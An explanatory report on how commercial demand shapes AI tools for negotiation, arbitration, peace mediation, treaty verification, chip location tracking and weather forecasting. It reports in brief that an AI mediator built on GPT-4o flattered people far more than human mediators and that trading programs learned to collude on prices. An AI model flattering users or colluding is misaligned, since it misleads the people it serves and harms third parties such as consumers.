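Training in the use of AI for mediation is at an early stage. The Conflux Center, which works on conflict resolution, and the Open Knowledge Foundation (OKFN), a nonprofit that promotes open data, organised an online course for September 2026 called "AI as a Tool in Conflict Resolution". OKFN's *A Peace Negotiator’s Guide to AI* (2026) says it is for staff of the UN, the African Union, the European Union and similar bodies, as well as governments, charities and universities. The two organisations also planned an international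 summit for October. Miloš Strugar, a UN mediation adviser who co-founded Conflux, told OKFN that conflict resolution needs "superior human intelligence", which suggests the course is not meant to promote automated peacemaking.

Nobody seems to publish a total for what governments and foundations spend on AI for peace mediation, so their spending is hard to compare with commercial spending. A course and a summit are useful, but they cost much less than building and testing a new system. The Habermas Machine, the most thoroughly tested mediator of this kind, came from a company with large profits from other products, as did AlphaFold and Cicero.

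The experiments needn't have been expensive. Paying 5,734 participants £15 each, for example, would cost about £86,000, with salaries and computing on top. A foundation could easily afford that, so a lack of rich customers doesn't fully explain why so few groups have done similar work.

### Suppliers too small for a human buyer

Commercial negotiation has been automated for longer and on a much larger scale. Walmart has over 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues explain in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that hiring more buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than it gained. Walmart instead used a chatbot from Pactum that makes offers and counteroffers within limits Walmart sets.

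In the first pilot, the chatbot made deals with 64% of suppliers, took 11 days on average and saved Walmart 1.5%, according to ASCM, a supply-chain association. Walmart then extended it to the United States, Chile and South Africa. The chatbot later made deals with 68% of suppliers and saved 3%. It can hold 2,000 negotiations at once.

Pactum has more than 50 large customers. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* reports over 50,000 negotiations by one of its products and more than $21 million in discounts, or about $420 per negotiation. At $60 an hour, a human buyer would cost that much in seven hours. The software is valuable because it makes small negotiations worthwhile, but these figures don't show that it bargains better than a good human buyer.

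Small negotiations add up at a big company. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* reports typical cost reductions of 1% to 7%. In 2021, Pactum co-founder Martin Rand told Fortune that the average Fortune 500 company had $240 million locked in inefficient small deals that its staff couldn't renegotiate. Rand had a commercial interest in that figure, but even a small fraction of it would pay for the software. Other companies have bought similar systems. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* mentions Vodafone, Deutsche Telekom and the shipping company Maersk, where a person still approves the final agreement.

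The buyer's gain often comes at the supplier's expense. Buyers commonly want to pay suppliers later, and Pactum reports a median extension of 30 days among suppliers that improved their terms. For example, a supplier owed $100,000 might agree to wait another 30 days. If the buyer can borrow at 5% a year and the supplier at 10%, the buyer gains about $410 and the supplier loses about $820. Because they are worse off together, a neutral mediator would advise against the change unless it was part of a better overall deal, but the buyer still has every reason to have its own software ask for it.

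Other deals do leave both sides better off. A supplier short of cash may gladly give a discount for faster payment, which Pactum's software can also offer. Pactum reports that 82% of suppliers in Walmart's campaign to standardise payment terms said they preferred the chatbot to a human. The preference is believable, since many small suppliers had little chance to negotiate before, but it doesn't show that they got good terms.

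### An arbitrator that needs two customers

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which both sides accept a neutral person's decision. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international centre launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

The system learned from arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 earlier construction cases, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It summarises each side's case, lets both sides correct the summaries and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

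AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions 20% to 25% faster. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* relays a more optimistic projection of 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be at least 40% faster. These figures all come from tests or projections rather than a record of real cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator hadn't issued an award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it.

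A company can decide on its own to use Pactum, but it can't choose an arbitrator without its opponent's consent. The side that owes money may be in no hurry to resolve the dispute, and once a dispute has started, either side may distrust anything the other suggests. Companies could name an AI arbitrator in their contracts in advance, but then they would have to trust it before they had seen it work.

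Using AI in arbitration also carries a legal risk. A Canadian decision set aside an arbitrator's award because of overreliance on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. Saving money on an award isn't worthwhile if the losing party can get it set aside.

AAA-ICDR also offers a simulator that predicts the outcome from one side's documents alone. It needs only one willing customer, so it may well spread faster than a tool both sides must agree to use, though it doesn't settle disputes by itself.

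### When one side has the better model

If AI bargains for both sides, the quality of each side's model could affect who gets the better deal. *Project Deal* (2026) reports a test of this that Anthropic ran in December 2025 with 69 of its employees, who had a budget of $100 each. A Claude model interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then traded real belongings for them. The employees couldn't intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

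Anthropic ran the market four times, but only one run determined who got what. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Result | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Number of deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
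| Fairness rating of deals (4 is perfectly fair) | 4.05 instead of 4.06 |

The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth 12% to 13% of a typical item's price. In one case Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice, and they rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, which could easily be chance.

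Anthropic's staff are not typical customers, and they were trading spare belongings with colleagues. A supplier whose business depends on a contract would probably look more closely at the outcome. But if customers can't tell that they are losing, weak agents could stay on the market for a long time, and some of their users would be people who can't afford better ones.

Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service. They would be paying in large part for an advantage over somebody else. When a seller's agent gets an extra $2.68 for the same item, the buyer pays an extra $2.68. If everyone upgrades to better models, the advantage disappears but everyone still pays for the models, much as in the race between trading firms. The additional deals Opus made are more valuable to society because both sides presumably wanted them.

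Better models also can't remove every obstacle to a deal. Suppose a seller would accept anything above some minimum and a buyer would pay anything below some maximum. Each limit is private and equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and each side has a reason to misstate its own. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, without an outside subsidy, no voluntary procedure can always produce a deal when one would benefit both sides. In this example, the best possible procedure produces a deal only if the buyer's maximum is at least $25 above the seller's minimum, and it loses about 16% of the possible gains. A perfectly intelligent mediator would face the same limit if the two sides were as strategic as these. It could do better if it could verify what they told it, or if they valued a reputation for honesty.

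### Does office software pay for peace mediation?

General-purpose models can make even a tool with little expected revenue worth building, as in the earlier example of border disputes. If an ordinary chatbot can mediate, peace mediators' lack of money hardly matters. This is a serious objection to the claim that commercial demand decides what gets built.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) provides some of the best support for this objection. Bergen and Kraus used GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model, to do part of a professional mediator's job. Mediators often talk to each side separately before a negotiation to find out what it wants, but many skip this step because it takes time and money. The researchers instructed separate copies of the model to talk to the person, predict their preferences, check each reply and write a report.

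Thirty-eight students prepared for an argument with imaginary roommates about chores, noise and guests, 20 by talking to the AI and 18 by talking to professional mediators. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, and the AI's predictions of what people wanted had a 36% lower typical error than the professionals'. The study was small, and no negotiation followed. Still, the AI, which had no special training, did roughly as well as the professionals.

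The AI mediator also flattered people. About 37% of its messages contained praise or agreement, compared with 19% of the professionals' messages. People who had talked to the AI cared slightly more about the disputed issues afterward, while those who had talked to a person cared less, and caring less should make compromise easier. Commercial chatbots have a reputation for flattery, perhaps because users like it, and a mediator that runs on one may flatter people too. In a second study, the researchers cut the rate to 17% just by changing the AI's instructions.

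The Habermas Machine, however, is evidence that special training still mattered in 2024. It ran on Chinchilla, a fairly small and old model that DeepMind had trained further on people's actual rankings, and it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only been given instructions. General-purpose models have improved enormously since then, so the result might not hold today. The extra training also costs little compared with developing a general-purpose model.

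Timing better supports the claim about commercial demand. Pactum was negotiating for Walmart by April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. A rich customer got its narrow system early, while mediators of political disputes mostly had to wait for general-purpose models. The delay was a few years at most, and it will probably be shorter for tools invented now.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* accepts much of the objection but argues that adoption will be uneven. It expects businesses to take up AI for facilitating meetings, negotiating, settling disputes and finding partners, because faster and cheaper methods save them money. It expects three other uses to lag:

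- diplomacy, where the stakes may be highest but adoption is probably slower than in business;
- coordination among very large groups, such as whole societies;
- confidential monitoring, in which an AI inspector checks that somebody is keeping a deal without revealing their secrets.

Commercial incentives have less influence on governments and the general public than on companies, and some of these tools may need a lot of computing, which favours wealthy users. Confidential monitoring may also need a large investment before it works at all, while its benefits are spread widely. Arrow expected private money to fall short in this situation, and Forethought accordingly wants governments and philanthropists to pay.

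The evidence so far fits this forecast fairly well, although Forethought doesn't estimate how long the lags will be. Pactum's software has run tens of thousands of negotiations, while peace mediators are taking introductory courses. The AI arbitrator is an exception, because it is meant for paying customers but still hadn't issued an award months after its launch. Forethought does say that arbitration depends on trust and recognition by courts, which a better model doesn't automatically bring. The cost of computing seems the obstacle least likely to last, because prices keep falling.

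General-purpose models therefore weaken the link between revenue and invention more than the link between revenue and use. A foreign ministry can rent the same model as Walmart for the same price, but it still needs somebody to test the model on diplomatic problems, protect the ministry's secrets and persuade the other side to accept the model. Office workers' subscriptions don't pay for this work.

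### Help for cartels and coup plotters

Helping some people coordinate can harm others. Forethought warns that the tools it proposes, especially the confidential ones, could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and small groups plot coups.

Whether a cartel holds can depend on how quickly cheating is discovered. Suppose two companies secretly agree to keep prices high, and each earns $10 million a month. Either could earn $16 million a month by quietly undercutting the other, but once the other finds out, a price war cuts both companies' earnings to $4 million a month for six months. If discovery takes a year, the cheat gains $72 million before losing $36 million, so the agreement will probably collapse. If it takes one month, the cheat gains $6 million and loses $36 million, so both companies keep their word.

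An AI inspector that could check each company's prices without revealing its other records to rivals would make a cartel much more stable. A similar inspector would do the same for an arms control treaty between two countries. The trading programs that Dou and colleagues studied learned to trade less aggressively without an inspector, and real companies could use tools designed to help them collude.

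Commercial demand may even favour the harmful uses. Three companies that fix prices share the whole gain, so they can afford expensive software, but nobody can charge the millions of people who would benefit from a climate agreement. Forethought makes the related point that small groups with clear interests often find it easier to act together. Competition law discourages reputable companies from selling to a cartel, but a general-purpose model could do much of the work without the seller knowing.

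Forethought still favours developing some of these tools. It argues that people will eventually build them anyway, and that everyone else could use them to organise against a cartel or a coup. The second argument is plausible for open tools that large groups can use, such as a public version of the Habermas Machine, and Forethought thinks transparent facilitation has little potential for misuse. The argument is less convincing for secret tools, because the public can't organise against a plot it doesn't know about.

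If the operator of a matchmaking or negotiation service can read everything that users tell it, the operator can spot a conspiracy, but a government that controls the operator can also find its peaceful opponents. Forethought describes this trade-off as unresolved and asks for more work on it before such services become common.

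## Verifying treaties

A treaty is more likely to last if its members expect to discover cheating quickly. A government that thinks its rival is secretly breaking an arms control agreement has a reason to break it too, or to refuse to sign. Verification means checking whether the parties comply. For nuclear weapons, two bodies in Vienna do much of this work. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) looks for nuclear explosions, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from civilian sites into weapons.

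### From declaration to judgement

Most verification follows the same five steps:

1. Governments declare what they have, such as the amount of uranium at each plant.
2. Sensors, cameras and inspectors collect evidence.
3. Analysts compare the evidence with the declarations and flag anything odd.
4. Inspectors follow up by asking questions, taking samples or visiting the site.
5. Governments judge whether somebody broke the agreement and decide what to do about it.

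AI has helped most with flagging, because sensors and cameras produce more data than people can review. It can help much less with the last two steps, which depend on access and politics.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, so it needs few declarations, and verification starts with sensors. As *The power of verification* (2025) explains, the data go to a centre in Vienna, which processes them around the clock and shares them with every country that has signed. Each government then reaches its own conclusion. Many need help with this, and CTBTO's *2026 NDC Workshop* page advertises an exercise in Cairo this month in which national experts practise every step from the first detection to a report for their government. On-site inspections can't take place until the treaty enters into force, and the United States and China are among the countries that still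 have to ratify it.

Without inspections, a dispute can stay unresolved indefinitely. The American official Thomas DiNanno has said that China conducted a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO reported no seismic event that day consistent with a nuclear explosion. According to *an example of regional seismicity* (2026), the explosion may have been too small for the CTBTO's network to detect, its data centre may have missed it, or there may have been no explosion. Better software could make the data centre less likely to miss an explosion, but it can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up.

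### Finding explosions among earthquakes

The CTBTO's network has 307 of its planned 321 facilities, which send 36 gigabytes of data to Vienna each day, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*. That amount is small by the standards of commercial AI. The trading firm XTX Markets has enough storage for about 76,000 years of this data.

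Working out what caused each signal is difficult. Earthquakes, mining blasts and passing lorries all shake the ground, and one earthquake reaches different stations at different times. The CTBTO's original software grouped signals that might have come from the same event. A machine learning system called VISA instead starts with possible events, calculates which stations should have recorded each one and when, and searches for the set of events that best explains all the data.

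This method can also use the absence of a signal as evidence. Suppose a station would detect an explosion of a certain size 90% of the time but recorded nothing. Ignoring background noise, recording nothing is ten times as likely if there was no explosion, so it counts heavily against one.

VISA missed 60% fewer events than the original system and often located them more accurately, according to NDTV's *New software being used to detect nuclear tests*, an older report on work by Erik Sudderth, then at Brown University, and his colleagues. If the old software missed 30 events in every 100 (an invented figure), VISA would miss 12. The data centre has since added a version of VISA to its routine analysis. VISA is superhuman in the same sense as IsoDDE, because it clearly beats the best earlier tool at this step, although analysts still review its findings. Academics built VISA, and the main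 customer was an international organisation with a legal duty to look for explosions.

Machine learning has produced fewer results so far in other parts of the CTBTO's work. Seismic data alone can't prove that an explosion was nuclear, so the network also samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, and scientists use weather models to trace them back to a source. For a recent workshop on this subject, the CTBTO was still asking the basic question of how to use machine learning.

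### Cameras and satellite images at the IAEA

The IAEA monitors more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, and has roughly 1,400 surveillance cameras. A typical camera takes pictures of a storage pond or a reactor hall at set intervals for months. Almost all the pictures show nothing of interest, but an inspector has to find any that show, for example, someone moving a container of spent fuel without declaring it.

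Simple review software flags every picture that differs from the one before, including those of workers walking past or lights going on. The IAEA and its partners have been developing software that recognises particular objects, so that an inspector could look only at pictures in which a fuel container appears or moves. The agency has published little about the software's accuracy in routine use, so it is hard to say how much time it saves.

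The IAEA also buys commercial satellite images, which are most useful where inspectors can't go. North Korea expelled them in 2009, and the agency has since monitored the country's nuclear sites largely by satellite, looking for new buildings, vehicles and signs that a reactor is running. AI can sort through images and highlight changes, but it has few examples of secret nuclear plants to learn from, and a government hiding one can make it look like a warehouse.

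Both organisations are small buyers. The CTBTO has a budget of about $130 million a year. The IAEA's regular budget is more than €400 million a year, of which a little over a third goes on verification. Neither appears to publish a separate figure for AI. If the CTBTO spent 5% of its budget on AI, it would spend $6.5 million a year, about a fifth of what Ricursive spent developing Ripple. XTX's spending on its data centre in Finland already roughly equals the IAEA's annual regular budget.

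### Ten false alarms for every violator

More money wouldn't remove the basic statistical problem that violations are rare. Suppose a treaty covers 10,000 sites and one of them is breaking the rules. A detector that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest sites would be excellent by the standards of most software, but it would still flag about ten honest sites while looking for the one violator.

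| | Sites | Share flagged | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 1 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 0.1% | 10.0 |

There are about ten false alarms for every real one, so a flagged site has about a 9% chance of being in violation. The detector is still very useful if inspectors can visit all 11 flagged sites, because it saves them from searching the other 9,989. But a government that treats each alarm as proof will make about ten false accusations for every correct one.

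The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector runs. If it checks every site once a day and its errors are unrelated from day to day, it produces about 3,650 false alarms a year, more than the number of inspections and other site visits the IAEA usually makes.

A second, independent check can greatly reduce false alarms. If analysts examine satellite images of each flagged site, and this catches 95% of violators while wrongly flagging 1% of honest sites, the expected number of false alarms falls from ten to 0.1, and the chance that a site flagged by both checks is guilty rises to 90%. But the checks have to fail for different reasons, so the second adds very little if both rely on the same misleading declaration.

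Another problem is that nobody could measure the 99% figure, because there are very few known violators to test a detector on, although there are plenty of honest sites on which to measure false alarms. North Korea's six announced nuclear tests are the only ones since the late 1990s, and the CTBTO's network detected all of them. But a system that detected only 61% of tests would still have a 5% chance of detecting all six (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). A detector would have to catch about 300 violations in a row to show with the same confidence that it catches at least 99% of them.

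North Korea also announced its tests, while a treaty violator would try to hide one. An organisation can pay a team to try to fool the detector, or test it on mining blasts and simulated explosions. These are sensible substitutes for a real hidden test, but they only measure how well the detector handles tricks that the defending side has thought of.

### A market with hardly any buyers

Verification software has few potential customers, and all the important ones are governments or organisations that governments control. Suppose a tool costs $20 million to develop. Pactum could recover that from its 50 or so large customers at $400,000 each. A company selling only to the CTBTO and the IAEA would need $10 million from each, which is nearly 8% of the CTBTO's annual budget. Once a company has built the tool, a lone buyer can also push for a price that barely covers the cost of running it, and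 a company that expects this may never build it. Governments could reduce that risk by committing in advance to buy the tool.

The tool must also satisfy rivals at the same time, much as an AI arbitrator needs the consent of both sides. Nuclear weapons inspections show how awkward this is. An inspector might want to measure a warhead's radiation to check that it is real, but the measurements could reveal how it works. One solution is an information barrier, a device that makes the measurement and shows only a green or red light. The inspecting country then worries that its host has rigged the light, and the host worries that the inspectors have hidden a transmitter inside. The two countries can build the device together, or make several copies and let one side choose at random which to use and which to take apart. These precautions are slow, and they bring a company no extra sales.

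Secrecy also makes development harder. The IAEA can't publish pictures from inside nuclear plants for researchers to train models on, and host countries may object even to storing them on a company's servers. An outside builder therefore lacks both the data and a good way to show that its product works. Forethought expects that monitoring will need money from governments and philanthropists, which seems well founded in this case.

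### What verification borrows from other industries

Treaty inspectors benefit from tools that other customers have paid for, and satellite imagery is the best example. The American company Planet photographs nearly all the Earth's land every day and sells the pictures to farmers, insurers and governments. In 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, used Planet's images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert near Yumen. A university could not have afforded its own satellites for this. But the market is only partly private, because defence and intelligence agencies are among the industry's biggest customers, and a company may withhold images if its government asks.

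Banks use similar methods to find money laundering, which also involves a few guilty parties hidden among a huge number of honest ones, and they have the same trouble with false alarms. They pay for the software largely because regulators fine banks that don't look for it. Insurers want to know whether a ship they cover is visiting a forbidden port, so they buy software that detects when a vessel switches off its tracking signal or fakes its position. The same software can help monitor sanctions on North Korea.

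Investigators can often reuse the records as well as the software. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified three routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach users in China. It combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records, none of which were created to track AI chips.

These spillovers are strongest where a treaty violation leaves traces that businesses already have a reason to record. They don't help much inside a closed building, where inspectors may have to confirm what is in a warhead without learning how it works. Insurers and farmers have no need for tools that do this.

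### Agreements about AI itself

There is no treaty limiting the development of advanced AI, but researchers have worked out in some detail how governments could verify one. Many proposals focus on computing power, which is easier to monitor than ideas because it requires large numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would regulate any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, from 10²¹ in the strictest to 10²⁵ in the loosest.

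*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to find out where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run, and whether the model one country shows another is the one it uses. It assumes that the violator is a well-resourced government and that leaders strongly want the agreement to work.

| Mechanism | What it could check | Readiness in 2024 |
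|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Whether declared chips are still there | Possible immediately, with access |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Almost any claim | Well established elsewhere |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Whether chips can train a large model together | Minor changes to existing technology |
| A tamper-proof processor next to each chip | What the chip is computing | Under two years to design and test one version |
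| Rerunning declared work in a data centre both sides trust | Whether usage records are true | Needs years of preparation |

The slow connections would hinder training a model much more than using it, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its parameters. For a model the size of Ripple, with 65 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full update is 130 gigabytes, while a page of text is a few kilobytes. A group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside world could answer users' questions but would be almost useless for a large joint training run. Cheaters could compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the limit on connection speed would need a generous safety margin.

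Checking usage records is more demanding. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, which gives it about 175 million chip-hours a year. If a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations, a run of that size would take 6.9 million chip-hours, or 4% of the year's total, so an inspector who can account for 95% of the centre's work could still miss a violation. If the limit were 10²³ operations, a run using the whole data centre would reach it in about three and a half hours.

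Random checks make this more manageable. If 4% of the records are false, rerunning 75 randomly chosen pieces of equal length gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.04% are false, the same chance requires about 7,500 reruns. But the work may contain a country's most valuable secrets, so both sides have to trust the place where inspectors rerun it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

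They conclude that verification is probably feasible even at short notice if countries allow enough physical access, although most of the technical methods still need years of development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, similarly finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, while others would require major investment. Both conclusions concern what governments could do if they wanted to. AI training is also changing, as better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing and new methods let them spread a training run over many small sites.

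Nonprofits and universities have done much of the published research. Scher and Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and two of the three people who wrote the review of treaty proposals belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, both nonprofits. Building secure processors and testing them against government hackers costs much more than paying a few researchers to write a survey, and no treaty organisation yet exists that could order them.

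Commercial demand pays for some of the technology that treaty verification could use. NVIDIA's newer chips offer confidential computing, which protects data and software even from the owner of the machine they run on. Banks and hospitals want this when they rent computers. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to let one government test another's model without seeing its inner workings. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could resist an attack by a powerful state, and ordinary customers have less reason to pay for that much protection.

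### Chip location checks and demand created by law

There is suddenly a market for one part of AI verification. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise emphasises that such figures are very uncertain because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

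A server at a known location can help verify where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, which carries a digital signature that only that chip can produce. Since nothing travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds to go there and back. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres and can't be in Shenzhen. Network congestion can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer, and repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes most of that error.

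The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports tracking, says locations are typically accurate to about 60 miles, enough to identify the right country almost every time. Exceptions include Johor, a hub of Malaysia's data-centre industry, which is just across a narrow strait from Singapore.

CSET compared signal timing with in-person, video and postal inspections, inventory software, and other ways of locating a chip. Only signal timing and in-person inspections met all its standards for accuracy and security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, in-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. CSET recommends signal timing for routine checks, plus a few in-person inspections.

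The method can't find a chip that is in a warehouse or switched off, although prolonged silence might be a reason to visit. A smuggler who extracts the secret key behind a chip's signature could also have another machine answer in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny physical differences in the hardware instead, and they matched chips correctly up to 100% of the time in small tests. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, so a Chinese company that rents one in Malaysia over the internet would pass the check.

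Location verification for AI chips is a clear example of a cheap tool with very low appropriability. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. NVIDIA earned about that much every hour last quarter from selling less advanced chips in China, where those sales totaled $2.4 billion. The main obstacle is that a chip company gains nothing from discovering that its products have gone to the wrong country, and may lose sales.

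The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would change the incentive by requiring exporters to check where advanced chips are. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to questions about his account.

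On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps American officials audit where chips are. NVIDIA gave no starting date for the requirement. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the software's signed identity checks work only on NVIDIA's two newest generations of chips. That limit may not be permanent, because Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have already demonstrated a similar method on the older H100.

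Three days later, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval the measures needed to join the package. Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Congress hadn't passed the package as of 5 December, but McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects it to pass all three bills by the end of the year. The Commerce Department had already tightened the rules on 16 November, when it began requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and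 prohibited Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they aren't allowed to buy.

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would adopt the location-checking software if it helped customers get export licences. *Location verification for export controls* presents chip tracking as a new use for the technology of GeoComply, a company known for checking that online gamblers are in places where gambling is legal. Export controls may give GeoComply a second market for technology it first sold because of gambling laws.

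The law may therefore produce in two years a capability that AI treaty researchers wanted but nobody would buy. That capability wouldn't yet be enough to verify a treaty. The Chip Security Act lets the US government check American companies' exports, and China has no part in designing or running the system. Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over suspicions that its chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown features, and they are unlikely to accept an American company's software as neutral. The bill doesn't require features that could disable a chip, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, but that may not reassure Beijing. A treaty would also have to cover chips designed in China. American lawmakers can't make Huawei install anything, so the company would need its own reason to do so.

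## Weather forecasting built on public data

Weather forecasting is the strongest counterexample to the claim that commercial demand decides which narrow superhuman AI systems get built, although companies did much of the building. Governments have paid for forecasting for well over a century and share much of the data. AI systems trained on this data now beat the best earlier forecasts on most measures. They help farmers, sailors and people in the path of a storm, most of whom pay nothing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) also uses weather models, to trace radioactive particles back to a possible nuclear test, and nobody had to find it a supplier.

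### Solving equations or learning from the past

A conventional forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund, produces the leading conventional forecast. It makes its analysis by combining measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with its own previous short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The analysis gives the temperature, wind and humidity at every point on a global grid. A supercomputer then solves the equations that govern how air, heat and water move to advance the whole grid a few minutes at a time.

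Physics-based forecasting improves when scientists refine the model or buy a faster computer, but it can't learn directly from past weather. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, does learn this way and contains no equations of motion (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). It takes the present state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then treats its prediction as the present and repeats the step, so a 10-day forecast takes 40 steps. Each state consists of about 236 million numbers, yet GraphCast finishes in under a minute on one chip, while the European centre's physics-based forecast took around an hour on a supercomputer.

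GraphCast was trained on past weather to reduce the squared error of its forecasts. Models trained this way produce blurred forecasts, especially many days ahead, because averaging the possible outcomes lowers the expected error. Suppose a storm will drop 20 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 800 if it is wrong, or 400 on average. A forecast of 10 millimetres for both towns always has an error of 200, so it scores better even though it describes something that can't happen.

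One solution is to make many forecasts and show how much they differ. Weather centres already did this by running physics-based models dozens of times from slightly different starting points, which produces a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 10 of an ensemble's 50 forecasts contain a storm, the chance of a storm is about 20%. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2023) produces an ensemble with a learned model. It starts each step from random noise and refines the noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere, so every run gives a different, sharp forecast.

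Scoring an ensemble takes a different formula. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

CRPS = average distance from the forecasts to the outcome − ½ × average distance between the forecasts.

In either of the two towns, a confident forecast of 10 millimetres scores 10. An ensemble in which half the forecasts show 20 millimetres and half show none scores 10 − 5 = 5, so a forecaster now gets a better, lower score by admitting uncertainty.

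Probabilities are also more useful than a single forecast. If preparing for a heatwave costs $1 million and failing to prepare would cost $20 million, a city should prepare whenever the chance of a heatwave exceeds 5%. At this cost ratio, Price and colleagues found that GenCast's forecasts of extreme heat one day ahead were worth 1.9 times as much as the physics-based ensemble's.

### Where the data and the scores came from

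These models relied on a public archive and a trusted test, as AlphaFold did with the Protein Data Bank and CASP. The European centre produced the archive, ERA5, for the European Union's Copernicus programme, mainly to support climate research. The centre ran a single version of its physics-based system over several decades of old observations, which filled the gaps between measurements and produced an hourly record of the global atmosphere that anyone can download. GraphCast trained on 39 years of this record and GenCast on 40.

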